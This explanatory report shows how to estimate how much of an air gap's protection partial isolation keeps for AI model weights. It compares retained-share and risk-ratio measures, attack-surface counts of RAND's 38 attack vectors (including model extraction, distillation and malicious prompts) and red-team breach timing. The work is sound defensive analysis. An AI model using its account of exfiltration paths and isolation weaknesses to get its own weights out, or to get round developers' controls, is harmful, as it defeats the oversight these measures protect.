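# Estimating how much protection partial isolation retains compared with a full air gap

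## What is being compared, and how to state the answer

A computer system behind an air gap has no network connection, wired or wireless, to any outside network. Data move in or out only on media that a person carries, such as a portable drive. Partial isolation, the usual compromise, cuts most of a system's connections but keeps some controlled ones so that people can still use the system from outside. Attackers can try to use those connections too, so partial isolation gives up some of the air gap's protection. To estimate how much protection remains, an analyst estimates the chance of a successful attack under each design and compares the results.

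Recent interest in the question centres on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without any monitoring or limits its developer imposed. Much of the vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND that drew on interviews with 32 security and AI experts. The report also shows the financial incentive for theft. It cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, but puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word).

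### Air gaps, and designs that stop short of one

People use "air gap" more loosely than the definition above allows. One widely cited definition requires only that two systems have no physical connection and that any data pass between them by hand, under human control. Read literally, this permits a Wi-Fi link. In *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, posted to a mailing list about security rules for companies that issue website certificates, Josefowitz (2022) replied to a proposal to add the words "or wirelessly". Josefowitz expected any separation called an air gap to hold until someone physically tampers with it. In an older sense, still found under *logical perimeter* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, "air gap" can mean the point where a suitable authority reviews a system's output before others receive it. That review could take place over a live network link.

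The term "air-gapped" is used loosely in AI security too. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives draft requirements for protecting AI systems against the most capable states. It describes its whole network as air-gapped, although encrypted links may join sites in different cities. It also describes the "Weight Enclaves" within that network, the rooms of machines that hold the model weights, as air-gapped subnetworks, even though new code and requests to the model cross their boundary through managed interfaces. Under the strict definition the enclaves are partially isolated, so an analyst who used one as the air-gapped baseline would be comparing one kind of partial isolation with another.

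In *Air-Gapped*, a paper for the security training organisation SANS, Nguyen (2026) describes isolation in modern architectures as an objective for controls to meet rather than a fixed condition. That may well be a good way to design a system, but a comparison needs a fixed baseline, which the strict definition provides.

Partial isolation takes a few main forms:

- A one-way link lets data travel in a single direction; the entry for NIST's *Data Diode* covers the basic device. In the version under NIST's *unidirectional gateway*, the hardware is physically unable to send anything back, and software copies databases and imitates servers so that ordinary programs still work.
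- A rate-limited gateway passes traffic in both directions but caps how much can leave per second. When the cap sits in hardware, an attacker who controls the software behind it still cannot raise it.
- A filtered connection passes only the traffic that its rules allow, judged by address, format or content. It fails when an attacker makes forbidden data look like permitted data.
- Remote access through a controlled host lets people operate the system from one monitored machine without moving files off it. An attacker who takes over that machine gets whatever its users could do.

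Real designs mix these. The direction of the one-way link matters a good deal. An inward link delivers updates and gives the weights no way out, but the same device pointed outwards would carry the weights as readily as logs.

### Why AI developers keep some connections

Developers have to train and serve models, and both jobs move data across the boundary. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), describes this traffic. A gateway receives users' requests, routes them to servers and returns the answers. Dedicated transfer machines bring in training data from outside storage, and some systems also fetch outside documents while composing a reply. Guo and Tomlinson note that some high-security centres can limit the rate of traffic through their gateways in both directions, and that protecting training data sometimes calls for physical air-gapping, but they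 don't present either measure as the normal arrangement.

Some uses of a model need a network connection more than others. Nevo and colleagues list five settings in which weights need protection: training, research on large trained models, the developer's own use, a public API, and installation on a customer's premises. A developer could in principle train a model behind an air gap, with staff carrying the data in, but could not run a public API that way. RAND's working assumption was that common uses need the model online, which limits how far a commercial developer can isolate it.

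That assumption may weaken. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a laboratory that is close to automating its own AI research and earns more from using a model internally than from paying customers. Such a laboratory could drop the public interface, but researchers in remote offices and AI systems running experiments outside the enclave would still need some way to reach the model.

The threat from attackers favours more isolation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) includes capable nation-states and sophisticated insiders in the threat model for any centre that trains frontier models. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues judged that a model that interacts with the internet could not feasibly be protected from the strongest attackers, and according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice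 at frontier AI organisations still falls short of protecting against such attackers. A developer may therefore find an ordinary connection too insecure and an air gap unworkable. Experts disagree about the value of partial isolation. Some of those whom Nevo and colleagues interviewed thought output limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

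### Attackers and security levels

Nevo and colleagues sort attacks into five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and define five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the tier that each should withstand. They describe each tier by the staff, time and budget of a single operation, and each figure marks the rough top of the tier.

| Tier | Staff and time | Budget | What the attacker starts with | Matching security level |
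|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Nothing | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2, professional opportunist | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack tools and servers | SL2: likely stops most professional opportunistic efforts |
| OC3, crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has far less money but real access | SL3: likely stops crime syndicates or insiders |
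| OC4, standard operation by a leading cyber-capable institution | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | SL4: likely stops most such operations |
| OC5, top-priority operation by a top institution | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

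The budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. An estimate for OC4 is therefore of little use for OC5, which also brings techniques that outsiders may not know exist. OC3 includes both an outside criminal group and a disgruntled employee because defending against either costs about the same. But they pose different problems for a study of isolation, because the employee may already be working on the protected side of the gap.

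The level definitions also contain no probabilities. "Likely" could mean 60% or 95%, and the wording for SL5 is even weaker. SL4 is a demanding benchmark, but knowing that a developer has reached it isn't enough to work out the chance that an OC4 attacker will get the weights this year.

### What has to be settled before any number means anything

"How much protection does the gateway keep?" has no answer until the analyst has fixed the asset, the attacker, the period and the harm.

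The answer depends first on which asset is being protected. A cap on outgoing data hinders the theft of a very large file but does little to prevent the theft of a small one. Model weights are large, but RAND points out that the architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, is compact enough for an engineer to carry out in memory. Thiergart and colleagues base their cap on the assumption that the weights are much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary, and they call for other controls where that does not hold. A gateway could therefore preserve most of an air gap's protection for the weights but almost none of it for a research idea worth nearly as much.

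The attacker matters just as much. An amateur may fail against all three designs and a top state programme may succeed against all three, so the choice of design changes little at either extreme and matters most for attackers in between. Averaging over attackers hides this, which is why the estimate has to be made separately for each tier of attacker.

Time is easy to overlook because many security judgements, including RAND's expert scores for attack methods, concern a single attempt. Suppose that one operation has a 5% chance of success and that ten independent ones run in a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Ten attempts is plausible, since Nevo and colleagues estimate that the top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year across all their targets. Real attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, though, because attackers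 learn from failure and one repair by the defender can spoil several attempts at once. At OC5, an operation that takes years may be only half done when a one-year window closes, so a low probability of success for that year would give little reassurance.

The comparison also depends on which harm is being considered. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a developer's assets, which means preventing anyone from stealing them, corrupting them or putting them out of use. An outbound cap helps prevent theft but doesn't stop poisoned training data from coming in, and carried media can bring poisoned data across an air gap too. An analyst who switched the harm from theft to sabotage would have to redo the whole comparison, and might find that the designs offer much more similar protection.

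Once those four are settled, the quantity to estimate is the residual risk, which is the probability that a named attacker obtains the asset within the stated period despite the defences.

### One terabyte, one year, three designs

A single example makes the methods easier to compare. A developer holds 1 terabyte of weights, a plausible size given that RAND already put frontier models in the terabytes in 2024. The harm is theft within one year, meaning the attacker comes to hold a complete, usable copy outside the developer's control. Each of the five attacker tiers gets a separate estimate.

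The developer can choose among three designs:

- In the connected design, the system has an ordinary, well-managed connection to the company network and through it to the internet.
- In the gateway design, one gateway is the only network link. Requests come in through it, and hardware caps what goes out at 1 megabit per second. Anything too big for the gateway travels on carried media.
- In the air-gapped design there is no network link at all, and staff carry everything in and out on media.

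At the capped rate, a terabyte would take only about three months to transfer, so the cap alone does not rule out a transfer of that size. Whether an attacker could go unnoticed for that long needs a separate estimate.

The comparison assumes that everything else, including the staff, suppliers, building and encryption, is the same across the three. In practice this is rarely true, because a company that pays for an air gap tends to pay for guards and vetting too. An analyst who compares two real sites may therefore credit the air gap with protection that came from the guards.

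The designs are also nested. Every attack route into the air-gapped system also exists in the gateway design, and every route into the gateway design exists in the connected one. This keeps the three risks in the expected order, which could otherwise reverse. For example, if an air gap forces staff to carry ten times as many drives as the gateway design does, and this attacker gets in through drives, the air-gapped system could be the riskier of the two.

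### The retained share and the risk ratio

Write p_connected, p_partial and p_airgap for the residual risk under each design. The retained share is the risk reduction from partial isolation divided by the risk reduction from an air gap, with the connected system as the starting point for both:

retained share = (p_connected − p_partial) / (p_connected − p_airgap)

A share of 100% means that the gateway does everything the air gap does. At 0% it does no better than the ordinary connection. The risk ratio drops the connected system and compares the two isolated designs directly:

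risk ratio = p_partial / p_airgap

Two sets of invented probabilities show how the measures can give different answers. The sets could describe the same three designs facing a capable attacker and a much stronger one.

| Attacker | Connected | Partial isolation | Air gap | Retained share | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 50% | 2.00 |
| Much stronger | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 20% | 1.29 |

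Against the capable attacker, the air gap reduces risk by 60 percentage points and partial isolation reduces it by 30, so partial isolation retains 50% of the air gap's protection. It still leaves the developer with twice as much risk as the air gap does, a risk ratio of 2. Against the much stronger attacker, the air gap reduces risk by 25 points and partial isolation by only 5. The share of protection retained falls to 20%, yet the risk ratio improves to 1.29.

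Partial isolation does not hold up better against the stronger attacker, even though its ratio is lower. The ratio is lower because the air gap itself fails 70% of the time, which leaves little room for any alternative to be worse. Even the ordinary connection, which fails 95% of the time, would have a ratio of only 0.95 / 0.70, or 1.36. The defender's chance of still having sole possession of the weights at the end of the year drops from 30% with the air gap to 10% with partial isolation.

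The share is also misleading on its own. "Half the protection" may sound tolerable because it doesn't show that the risk has doubled or that the air gap itself left a 30% risk. A report therefore needs both the share and the ratio, along with the three probabilities. Risks of 0.09, 0.06 and 0.03 also give a share of 50% and a ratio of 2, but a developer might reasonably accept an extra three percentage points of risk and not an extra thirty.

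The share is also unreliable when the air gap itself helps little, because dividing by a small number turns small errors in the estimates into large errors in the result. Suppose the three risks are 0.95, 0.92 and 0.90. The share is 0.03 / 0.05, or 60%. If the middle estimate were 0.94, the share would be 20%, and if it were 0.90, the share would be 100%. Nobody can estimate a state intelligence operation's chance of success to within two percentage points, so the share is almost uninformative in this case.

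In general, each percentage point of error in p_partial shifts the share by 1 / (p_connected − p_airgap) points. That is about 1.7 points for the capable attacker in the table, 4 for the much stronger one, and 20 in the example just given. Errors in p_connected and p_airgap add to this.

This problem appears at both ends of the attacker scale. Some of the experts whom Nevo and colleagues consulted believed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If they are right, the air gap removes hardly any risk at that tier, and the share is close to meaningless. An amateur might have a 2% chance against the connected system and a 1% chance against the air gap, so the denominator is again tiny. The risk ratio can also mislead for weak attackers, since a rise from 0.1% to 1% is a tenfold increase that few developers would spend much to avoid. Where the difference between p_connected and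 p_airgap is no larger than the uncertainty in the estimates, the analyst should give the three probabilities with their ranges and leave out the share.

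## Counting the ways in and out

An analyst can start without probabilities by listing the paths to the weights and checking which ones each design closes. Making the list takes little effort and doesn't require attacking the system. Researchers have long tried to turn such lists into measurements of a system's attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker can put data in or take data out. They designed their methods for software, but the same reasoning applies to a room of machines that holds model weights.

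### How researchers score an attack surface

In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing asked whether a new version of Windows was more secure than the last. They counted features that give an attacker an opening, such as network sockets (points where a program listens for traffic), services that start automatically and guest accounts. They did not rely on counting known bugs, because an attacker may use one that nobody has found yet. Howard had already listed 17 kinds of opening. Pincus and Wing added three more when they noticed that the list left out scripting engines, which run code embedded in web pages and emails.

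Each opening has a weight, and the score is the sum of the weights. An open socket adds 1.0. A named pipe, a channel between programs that outsiders generally can't reach over the internet, adds 0.8. A service adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it has administrator rights. A service with both adds 2.1, more than two open sockets.

Applying Microsoft's security checklist lowered the score for Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server from 598.3 to 395.4, a reduction of 34%. For Windows 2000, it lowered the score from 342.2 to 305.1, a reduction of 11%. Howard and colleagues report that machines locked down in this way escaped the Code Red worm altogether, so the size of the reduction was a poor guide to how much protection the changes gave against that worm.

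Manadhata and Wing later developed a more formal metric, which *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) describes as measuring the number and severity of the attack vectors open through a system's access points. It covers three kinds of resource. Methods are pieces of program code, which count as entry points if they receive data from outside and as exit points if they send data out. Channels are the links that the data travel along. Data items are stored objects, such as files, through which an attacker can pass data in or out indirectly. Each resource contributes a ratio:

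contribution = damage potential / effort

Damage potential rises with the privileges the resource would give an attacker, and effort rises with the access rights the attacker needs to use it. The analyst adds up the ratios of damage potential to effort separately for methods, channels and data items.

In the gateway design, the program that reads incoming requests is an entry point, the program that sends replies is an exit point, the link is a channel, and a log file that outside requests can fill is a data item. Suppose the request reader has full control of the gateway machine and accepts requests from anyone. If the analyst sets its damage potential at 5 and the effort at 1, it contributes 5/1 = 5. If the developer then strips its privileges (damage 2) and requires a login (effort 4), it contributes 2/4 = 0.5. A plain count would show one entry point both times. The weights capture a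 real difference between the two versions, but the analyst has to choose them, and the ones here are invented.

### Whether the scores predict anything

Most tests check whether software flaws cluster on the attack surface, and some evidence suggests they do. According to *A Grounded Theory Based Approach to Characterize Software Attack Surfaces* (2021), earlier studies found that applications with smaller attack surfaces were less vulnerable. In *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces*, Theisen, Herzig and colleagues proposed a shortcut for large programs, which is to treat the code that appears in crash records as the attack surface. When researchers applied this approach to the Firefox browser, 85.3% of 271 files with known vulnerabilities fell on that surface. That figure should be compared with the share of all files on the surface, since a surface containing 85% of all files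 would include about as many vulnerable ones by chance. In *Advanced Metrics for Risk-Based Attack Surface Approximation*, Theisen and Williams used millions of crashes from two versions of Windows and found that vulnerabilities were more likely near the edge of the system, where outside data arrive.

Predicting which flaws attackers will use is harder. Nayak, Marino and colleagues (2014), in *Some vulnerabilities are different than others*, argue that vulnerability counts and attack surfaces "do not provide a full picture" of the security of systems in use, partly because attackers never exploit some vulnerabilities. According to an estimate in USENIX's *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018), attackers exploit only about 15% of the vulnerabilities that become public. Attacks are also spread very unevenly among the vulnerabilities that are exploited. Allodi, in *The Heavy Tails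 of Vulnerability Exploitation*, analysed 75.7 million attacks recorded by Symantec's sensors between 2009 and 2012. The attacks involved 374 vulnerabilities, fewer than 10% of which accounted for more than 90% of the attacks.

One response is to count only the parts of the surface that attackers have actually used. *A Survey on Security Metrics* points out that this works for analysing past incidents but may not predict future ones, because attackers can turn to parts they have not used before. The attack data also come mostly from mass campaigns against ordinary computers. One analysis that USENIX cites covered 20 zero-days (vulnerabilities that the vendor does not yet know of or has not yet fixed). Two accounted for millions of attacks, and most of the others for only a few dozen. A developer worried about one patient attacker might have more to fear from the rarely used zero-days.

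None of these studies tests a count of the ways in and out against thefts from whole organisations, and none compares air-gapped sites with partially isolated ones. The evidence supports using an attack surface to decide where to look for flaws, but it doesn't show how much a smaller surface lowers the probability of theft.

### Sorting RAND's 38 attack vectors

For model weights, an analyst can take the list of paths from Nevo and colleagues, who identify 38 attack vectors in nine categories. They included a vector if they found evidence that it had been used successfully in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. They count any distinct method that brings an attacker closer to the weights as an attack vector, so a vector may complete a theft or be one step in a longer attack.

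Fifteen vectors need no live network connection to begin. Seven involve physical access, from planting a portable device to a military takeover. Three go through suppliers, and five are human intelligence operations, such as bribing or blackmailing an employee or getting a spy hired. Removing the network may still hinder what comes next. For example, a thief who gets into an engineer's laptop at a hotel will get further if the laptop can connect to the system that holds the weights.

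The table sorts all 38 vectors for the running example, using the connected design as the baseline. "Closed" means the attacker can no longer use the vector, "narrowed" means fewer openings for it remain, and "untouched" means the attacker can begin it as before. RAND does not sort its vectors this way, and another analyst could reasonably classify several of them differently.

| Category | Vectors | Gateway | Air gap |
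|---|---|---|---|
| Physical access | 7 | Untouched | Untouched |
| Supply chain | 3 | Untouched | Untouched |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Untouched | Untouched |
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Narrowed: code must get in through the gateway or on media | Narrowed: code must arrive on media |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Narrowed: a stolen password opens only what the gateway allows | Narrowed: someone has to use it on site |
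| Undermining access control | 4 | Narrowed: the gateway exposes less of the control system | Narrowed: the attacker needs media or a person inside |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Two narrowed; a less secure second copy of the weights is untouched | The same |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Three narrowed; malicious prompts and tampered AI software are untouched | Two closed and two narrowed; tampered AI software is untouched |
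| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps narrowed; leaked signals and methods for crossing air gaps are untouched | The same |

The gateway closes none of the 38 vectors, narrows 18 and leaves 20 untouched. The air gap closes two, narrows 17 and leaves 19 untouched. The two closed vectors are model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs weights from a model's answers, and distillation, in which an attacker trains an imitation on those answers. Both require sending the model many requests, which outsiders can't do without a connection. Counting both as closed overstates the air gap's protection, because an employee could collect answers on site and carry them out. Distillation also falls outside the running example, where theft means getting a complete copy of the weights.

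A retained share calculated from the tally depends heavily on how much credit a design gets for narrowing a vector. Each design scores one point for every vector it closes and between zero and one point for every vector it narrows, and the retained share is the gateway's score divided by the air gap's. If narrowing earns nothing, the gateway keeps 0% of the air gap's protection. It keeps 49% if narrowing earns a tenth of a point, 86% at half a point, and 95% at a full point.

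No fraction is correct for "narrowed", because the label covers very different situations. A remote attacker can send malicious data through the gateway to a vulnerable program at any time and try again after a failure, while with the air gap the same flaw is useful only if someone carries in a file that triggers it. Most of the difference between the designs is in rows where both have the same label.

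The list also mixes ways in with ways out, and a thief needs one of each. In the gateway design, the weights could leave by at least four exits, which are the capped link, carried media, leaked signals such as radio emissions, and removal of the hardware itself. The air gap has all of these except the capped link. If ten ways in could each be combined with any exit, the gateway design would have 40 complete routes and the air gap 30. But these counts may include exits that are far too slow for a terabyte.

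### Why a shorter list can be just as dangerous

The most obvious problem with counting vectors is that it gives them all equal weight. Social engineering, meaning tricking people into giving access, and a military takeover each count as one vector, although the experts RAND consulted gave the two very different likelihoods. The total also depends on how finely someone divides the list. Nevo and colleagues split attacks on software flaws into four vectors, according to how widely known the flaw is and how easily the attacker can obtain it, but treat social engineering as one. Dividing the list differently would change the total even if security stayed the same.

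In most cases, they say, an attacker needs only one vector to compromise an organisation. Suppose an attacker has ten independent paths to the weights, one with an 80% chance of success and nine with a 1% chance each, and tries them all. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.20 × 0.99^9, or about 82%. Closing the nine weak paths removes 90% of the paths but lowers the risk only to 80%. The risk would drop to about 9% if the developer closed just the strong path, which is 10% of the count.

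That calculation treats the paths as alternatives. When an attack needs several steps, blocking any one of them stops it, and if each of two steps has a 50% chance of success, the attack has a 25% chance. A list of attack methods doesn't show which are alternatives and which are steps in the same attack, so the analyst has to draw the routes as well as count the methods.

Closing a path can also send the attacker to another. If an attacker has time for one attempt and can choose between paths with an 80% and a 60% chance of success, closing the better one cuts the risk by 20 percentage points, because the attacker will take the other. How quickly attackers switch depends on who they are. USENIX cites work showing that mass attackers use the same exploit for two or three years before replacing it at scale. But some criminals will pay for new methods. Dumitraș (2014) reports that in 2013 the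 developer of Blackhole, a commercial kit for attacking web users, advertised a budget of $100,000 for buying zero-days. A state operation may already have other methods ready, so an analyst should assume rapid switching at OC4 and OC5.

Some paths will also be missing from the list. Nevo and colleagues assume that some attack vectors are unknown to security experts, particularly among those available to states. Even in ordinary software, lists can be very incomplete. *A Grounded Theory Based Approach to Characterize Software Attack Surfaces* found that earlier work covered, on average, only 6.7% of the code-level components it identified. The figure shows how much two careful lists of the same thing can differ, but it does not measure the share of attacks that would be unexpected, because it partly reflects how finely the study divided its categories.

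Paths missing from the count affect the comparison between designs as well as the total. An unknown method that works through carried media would threaten both the air gap and the gateway design, making the gateway's extra risk proportionally smaller. An unknown flaw in the gateway's hardware cap would make that extra risk larger, and a developer cannot assume that the two omissions cancel out.

### Connections at one moment and over a period

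Data still have a regular way in and out of an air-gapped system if staff carry drives across every week. Someone who inspects the system at a single moment will correctly find no connection to the outside, but the risk that matters to the developer builds up over a year.

Takashita (2026) gives a formula for this in *Reachability, Not Observation*. A is the set of connections that are always live, and R is the set that are live during only one slot of a repeating cycle of T slots. An inspector who looks at a random moment has a (T − 1)/T chance of seeing only the connections in A. A defender who doesn't know when each connection will be live has to block all |A| + |R| connections to keep the two sides apart for the whole cycle, where the bars mean "the number of".

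Suppose staff in the running example use five separate media channels, such as drives for software updates and drives for results, all during the same hour each week. For the air gap, A is empty and R contains five channels. The weekly cycle has 168 hourly slots, so a random inspection finds nothing 167 times out of 168. Watching for 24 consecutive hours from a random start gives only a 14% chance of seeing the transfers. The gateway design has the same five channels plus one permanent link. An inspector would usually count one connection for the gateway and none for the air gap, which makes the gateway look infinitely worse. Over the full week, the count is six for the gateway and five for the air gap.

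A permanent link can even make hidden links easier to miss. In a simulated network of 16,384 nodes, Takashita found that an inspector would typically see two links between the halves when 8,194 needed blocking. Takashita argues that an inspector who sees two links has less reason to suspect that the inspection was inadequate than one who sees none. Staff at a partially isolated site could make the same mistake by watching the gateway closely and neglecting the drives.

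The remedy is to inspect each drive when it crosses. Checking before the drive arrives or after the protected system has read it takes the same effort but gives no protection. One advantage for the defender is that the staff who carry the media also decide when transfers happen. The Stuxnet malware entered an air-gapped network on removable media, which Takashita interprets as a crossing at the one moment when a path was open.

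The paper is a preprint by one independent author, and its treatment of air gaps is a derivation with no new measurements. It also assumes in effect that inspecting a channel blocks it, but a real inspection can miss malicious code. The formula counts distinct channels, so a drive that crosses once a year counts the same as one that crosses every week, although their residual risks differ greatly. If each crossing independently gave the attacker a 0.5% chance of success, 52 crossings would give 1 − 0.995^52, or about 23%, and 26 would give about 12%. A useful inventory therefore records how often each path opens, for how long, and how much data can pass each time.

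The paths also change. Theisen and Williams found that the measured attack surface of software shifts over time, and a physical site changes as staff add suppliers, replace equipment or set up temporary links for maintenance. A list of paths may therefore be out of date within months.

### Finding forgotten paths and ranking designs

Despite these problems, the list is worth making, mainly because it turns up forgotten paths. Takashita planted eight unauthorised routes in a copy of a trading program. A check that traced which parts of the code could reach which others found all eight, while the existing check, which searched for forbidden names, found two. Takashita wrote the program and the tracing tool and chose the routes, so this is more a demonstration than an independent test.

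The tracing tool also had gaps. On a second program, it first reported three exposed functions that could reach a dangerous operation, instead of the correct 11, because it did not follow two kinds of connection in the code. A site that holds weights can do the equivalent of this tracing by following everything that crosses its boundary back to its source and forward to its destination. That includes software updates, backup drives, replacement parts and maintenance staff's laptops. A developer might also discover a second copy of the weights this way, on a less protected machine where neither the gateway nor the air gap would protect it.

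A list can also rank two designs if every path into one is also a path into the other. Otherwise, totals can be meaningless. In an example from Howard and colleagues, one system has many openings of one kind and none of another, while a second system has the reverse. The two could have the same total but be vulnerable to quite different attacks. Howard and colleagues advise comparing versions of the same system, one kind of opening at a time, and warn against using their score to compare Windows with Linux.

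The three designs in the running example are nested, so they meet the condition. The air gap is the safest and the connected system is the riskiest against every tier of attacker, and ranking the designs this way requires no weights or probabilities.

It does require the shared paths to be equally easy to use and the other defences to stay the same. Extra drives could break the first requirement. *A Survey on Security Metrics* gives an example that breaks the second. Uninstalling security software reduces the attack surface, since the software can itself be attacked, but does not necessarily make the system safer. Even when both requirements hold, the ranking gives only the order of the designs. A gateway that retained 5% of the air gap's protection and one that retained 95% could have the same list of paths.

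## Timing red teams against isolated systems

Measuring how much the three designs differ in protection requires trying to break into them. A developer can hire a red team, testers who attack a system with its owner's permission to find out how it fails, and record how long they take. If they reach the weights in two days through the ordinary connection and in two months through the gateway, the developer learns how much the gateway slowed the testers, which no inventory could show.

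Time-to-exfiltrate is the time from the start of an attack until the asset has left the system. It includes the time to reach the asset and the time to transfer it out. Red teams are mainly useful for estimating the first. The second depends largely on the size of the file and the speed of the outbound channel, so an analyst can calculate it separately.

### Setting up a fair comparison

Only the isolation should differ between tests. In the running example, the developer would build one copy of the system for each of the three designs and put a one-terabyte dummy file in each copy. Teams of similar skill would start with the same access and information, and the clock would stop at the same event in every test.

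Starting access can decide the result, so the team has to start outside the boundary, perhaps with the stolen login of an employee on the company network. That login is a good start in the connected design but nearly useless in the air-gapped design until the team finds a way to get a drive carried in. Letting testers begin inside the network is convenient, but a tester who starts at a machine next to the weights is already past the gateway or the gap, and all three designs will then take about as long to breach.

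The stopping event needs a definition too. "Reached the weights" could mean that the team has read part of the file, or that it can read the whole file and send data towards an exit. The second definition suits the running example better, because the transfer can begin then.

A team that has attacked one copy of the system has learned how it works, so it attacks the next copy faster regardless of the isolation. To keep this from biasing the comparison, the developer can give each team only one design, though differences in skill between teams then affect the result, or have every team attack all three designs in different orders.

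Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and City University in London worked through many of these problems in the early 1990s. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot in which students attacked a working university network of 22 Unix workstations and a shared file server. The researchers planned for 10 to 15 attackers and chose final-year students with a strong interest in computers, partly to keep skill roughly equal. Every student had an ordinary user account and physical access to the workstations but not the file server. The usual administrator ran the system as normal, and the researchers planted no vulnerabilities.

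The researchers wanted to measure effort instead of clock time, because a system's resistance is not tested while nobody is attacking it. They proposed measuring security as the probability that a system withstands a given amount of attacking effort without a breach. Effort is hard to reduce to one number because it includes the attacker's education, skill and experience as well as time and money. The researchers recruited similar students because they did not yet know how to include expertise in the measure.

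Schudel and Wood took up the same idea in a report for DARPA, the US defence research agency. According to Bellevue University, they proposed that an adversary's "work factor" is measurable and gives useful insight into the strengths and weaknesses of complex systems. Bellevue compares this with safe ratings, which specify how long a safe must withstand an attempted burglary. The comparison holds for a first attack but is weaker for a second. Someone who has cracked one safe still has to cut through the next, whereas an attacker who has spent a month finding a flaw in a gateway may be able to use it again in minutes. A measured time therefore applies to an attacker who starts with the same knowledge as the testers did.

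### How breach times are distributed

To estimate residual risk, the analyst needs to know how much breach times vary as well as their average, because a design that takes red teams six months to breach on average might still be breached in the first week fairly often.

Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used data from intrusion experiments to suggest that an attack has three phases. In the learning phase, the attacker rarely succeeds. In the standard phase, the attacker works through known methods and is much more likely to succeed. In the innovative phase, the attacker has run out of known methods and has to invent new ones, so the chance of success is small again.

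In the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution. This means that the chance of a breach in the next hour stays the same however long the attacker has already been trying. If the mean time is M, the probability of at least one breach within time t is:

P(breach by t) = 1 − e^(−t/M)

A later paper by other researchers, discussed below, puts the average in Jonsson's experiments at about four hours for a team of two nonprofessional attackers. With that mean, the chance of a breach is 63% after four hours and 86% after eight. According to the same paper, the four hours might be the team's combined time or the time each member spent, in which case the total would be eight person-hours. Because this ambiguity changes the estimated effort by a factor of two, a study should record both person-hours and elapsed time.

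The exponential formula is convenient because it needs only one number and engineers already use it to predict equipment failures, but the evidence for it comes from the phase in which known methods work. A well-isolated system may leave an attacker with few known methods, so most of the attack would take place in the innovative phase. Someone who finds a new technique could suddenly open every route that depends on it. It would therefore be risky to apply a breach rate from students with accounts on an ordinary network to a team trying to get past a hardware-capped gateway.

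### A model that estimates the time

Live tests are slow and expensive, so researchers have also tried to calculate how long a compromise would take. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, built a model for this at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre. They used it to estimate how much a set of security improvements had helped a small SCADA system, a computer network that controls industrial equipment.

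For each machine, the model combines three situations. The attacker may already have a working exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of one of the machine's known vulnerabilities. If not, the attacker has to find or write one. If that fails too, the attacker waits for a new vulnerability or discovers one. The expected time is:

T = t1·P1 + t2·(1 − P1)·(1 − u) + t3·u·(1 − P1)

P1 is the probability that the attacker has a ready exploit, and u is the probability that trying to find or write one fails. Using a ready exploit takes time t1 (one day), finding or writing one takes t2 (5.8 days per attempt), and waiting for a new vulnerability takes t3.

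P1 depends on the number of vulnerabilities on the machine, V, and the number of exploits the attacker owns, m, out of 9,447 vulnerabilities known at the time:

P1 = 1 − e^(−V·m/9447)

In the model, an expert has 450 exploits and can write one for any known vulnerability, so u is zero. On a machine with 19 vulnerabilities, P1 is about 0.60, and the expected time is 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 5.8, or about 2.9 days. If the owner fixes eight of the 19 (42%), P1 falls to 0.41 and the expected time rises to about 3.8 days, a delay of less than a day.

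*Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2006) applied the model to the whole network. The improvements had cut the number of security holes that a scanner found from 154 to 21, or 86%, but according to the abstract, estimated attack time rose by only about 3 to 30%, depending on the target and the attacker's skill. The quickest attack ran through the most vulnerable machine, where the count had dropped only from 19 to 11. The improvements also did not change the time allowed for reconnaissance (one day) or for working out how to control the equipment (two to 90 days, depending on skill).

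The 3 to 30% needs some care. In the body of the paper, nearly the same range, 2.6 to 29.1%, appears as the reduction in risk. McQueen and colleagues calculate that reduction by assuming that risk is inversely proportional to time:

risk reduction = 1 − (old time / new time)

By this formula, a 29.1% reduction in risk corresponds to 41% more time, not 30%. Either way, removing most of the holes added much less delay than the number removed would suggest.

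The formula's assumption matters more for isolation. The expert's full route to controlling the equipment took 5.9 days before the improvements and, by the same equations, about 6.8 days after them, which the formula converts to a 13% reduction in risk. But an attacker with a whole year, the period used in the running example, will almost certainly succeed either way, so the reduction over that period is close to zero. Delay lowers residual risk only if it pushes the attack past the end of the period, makes the attacker give up, or gives the defender time to notice.

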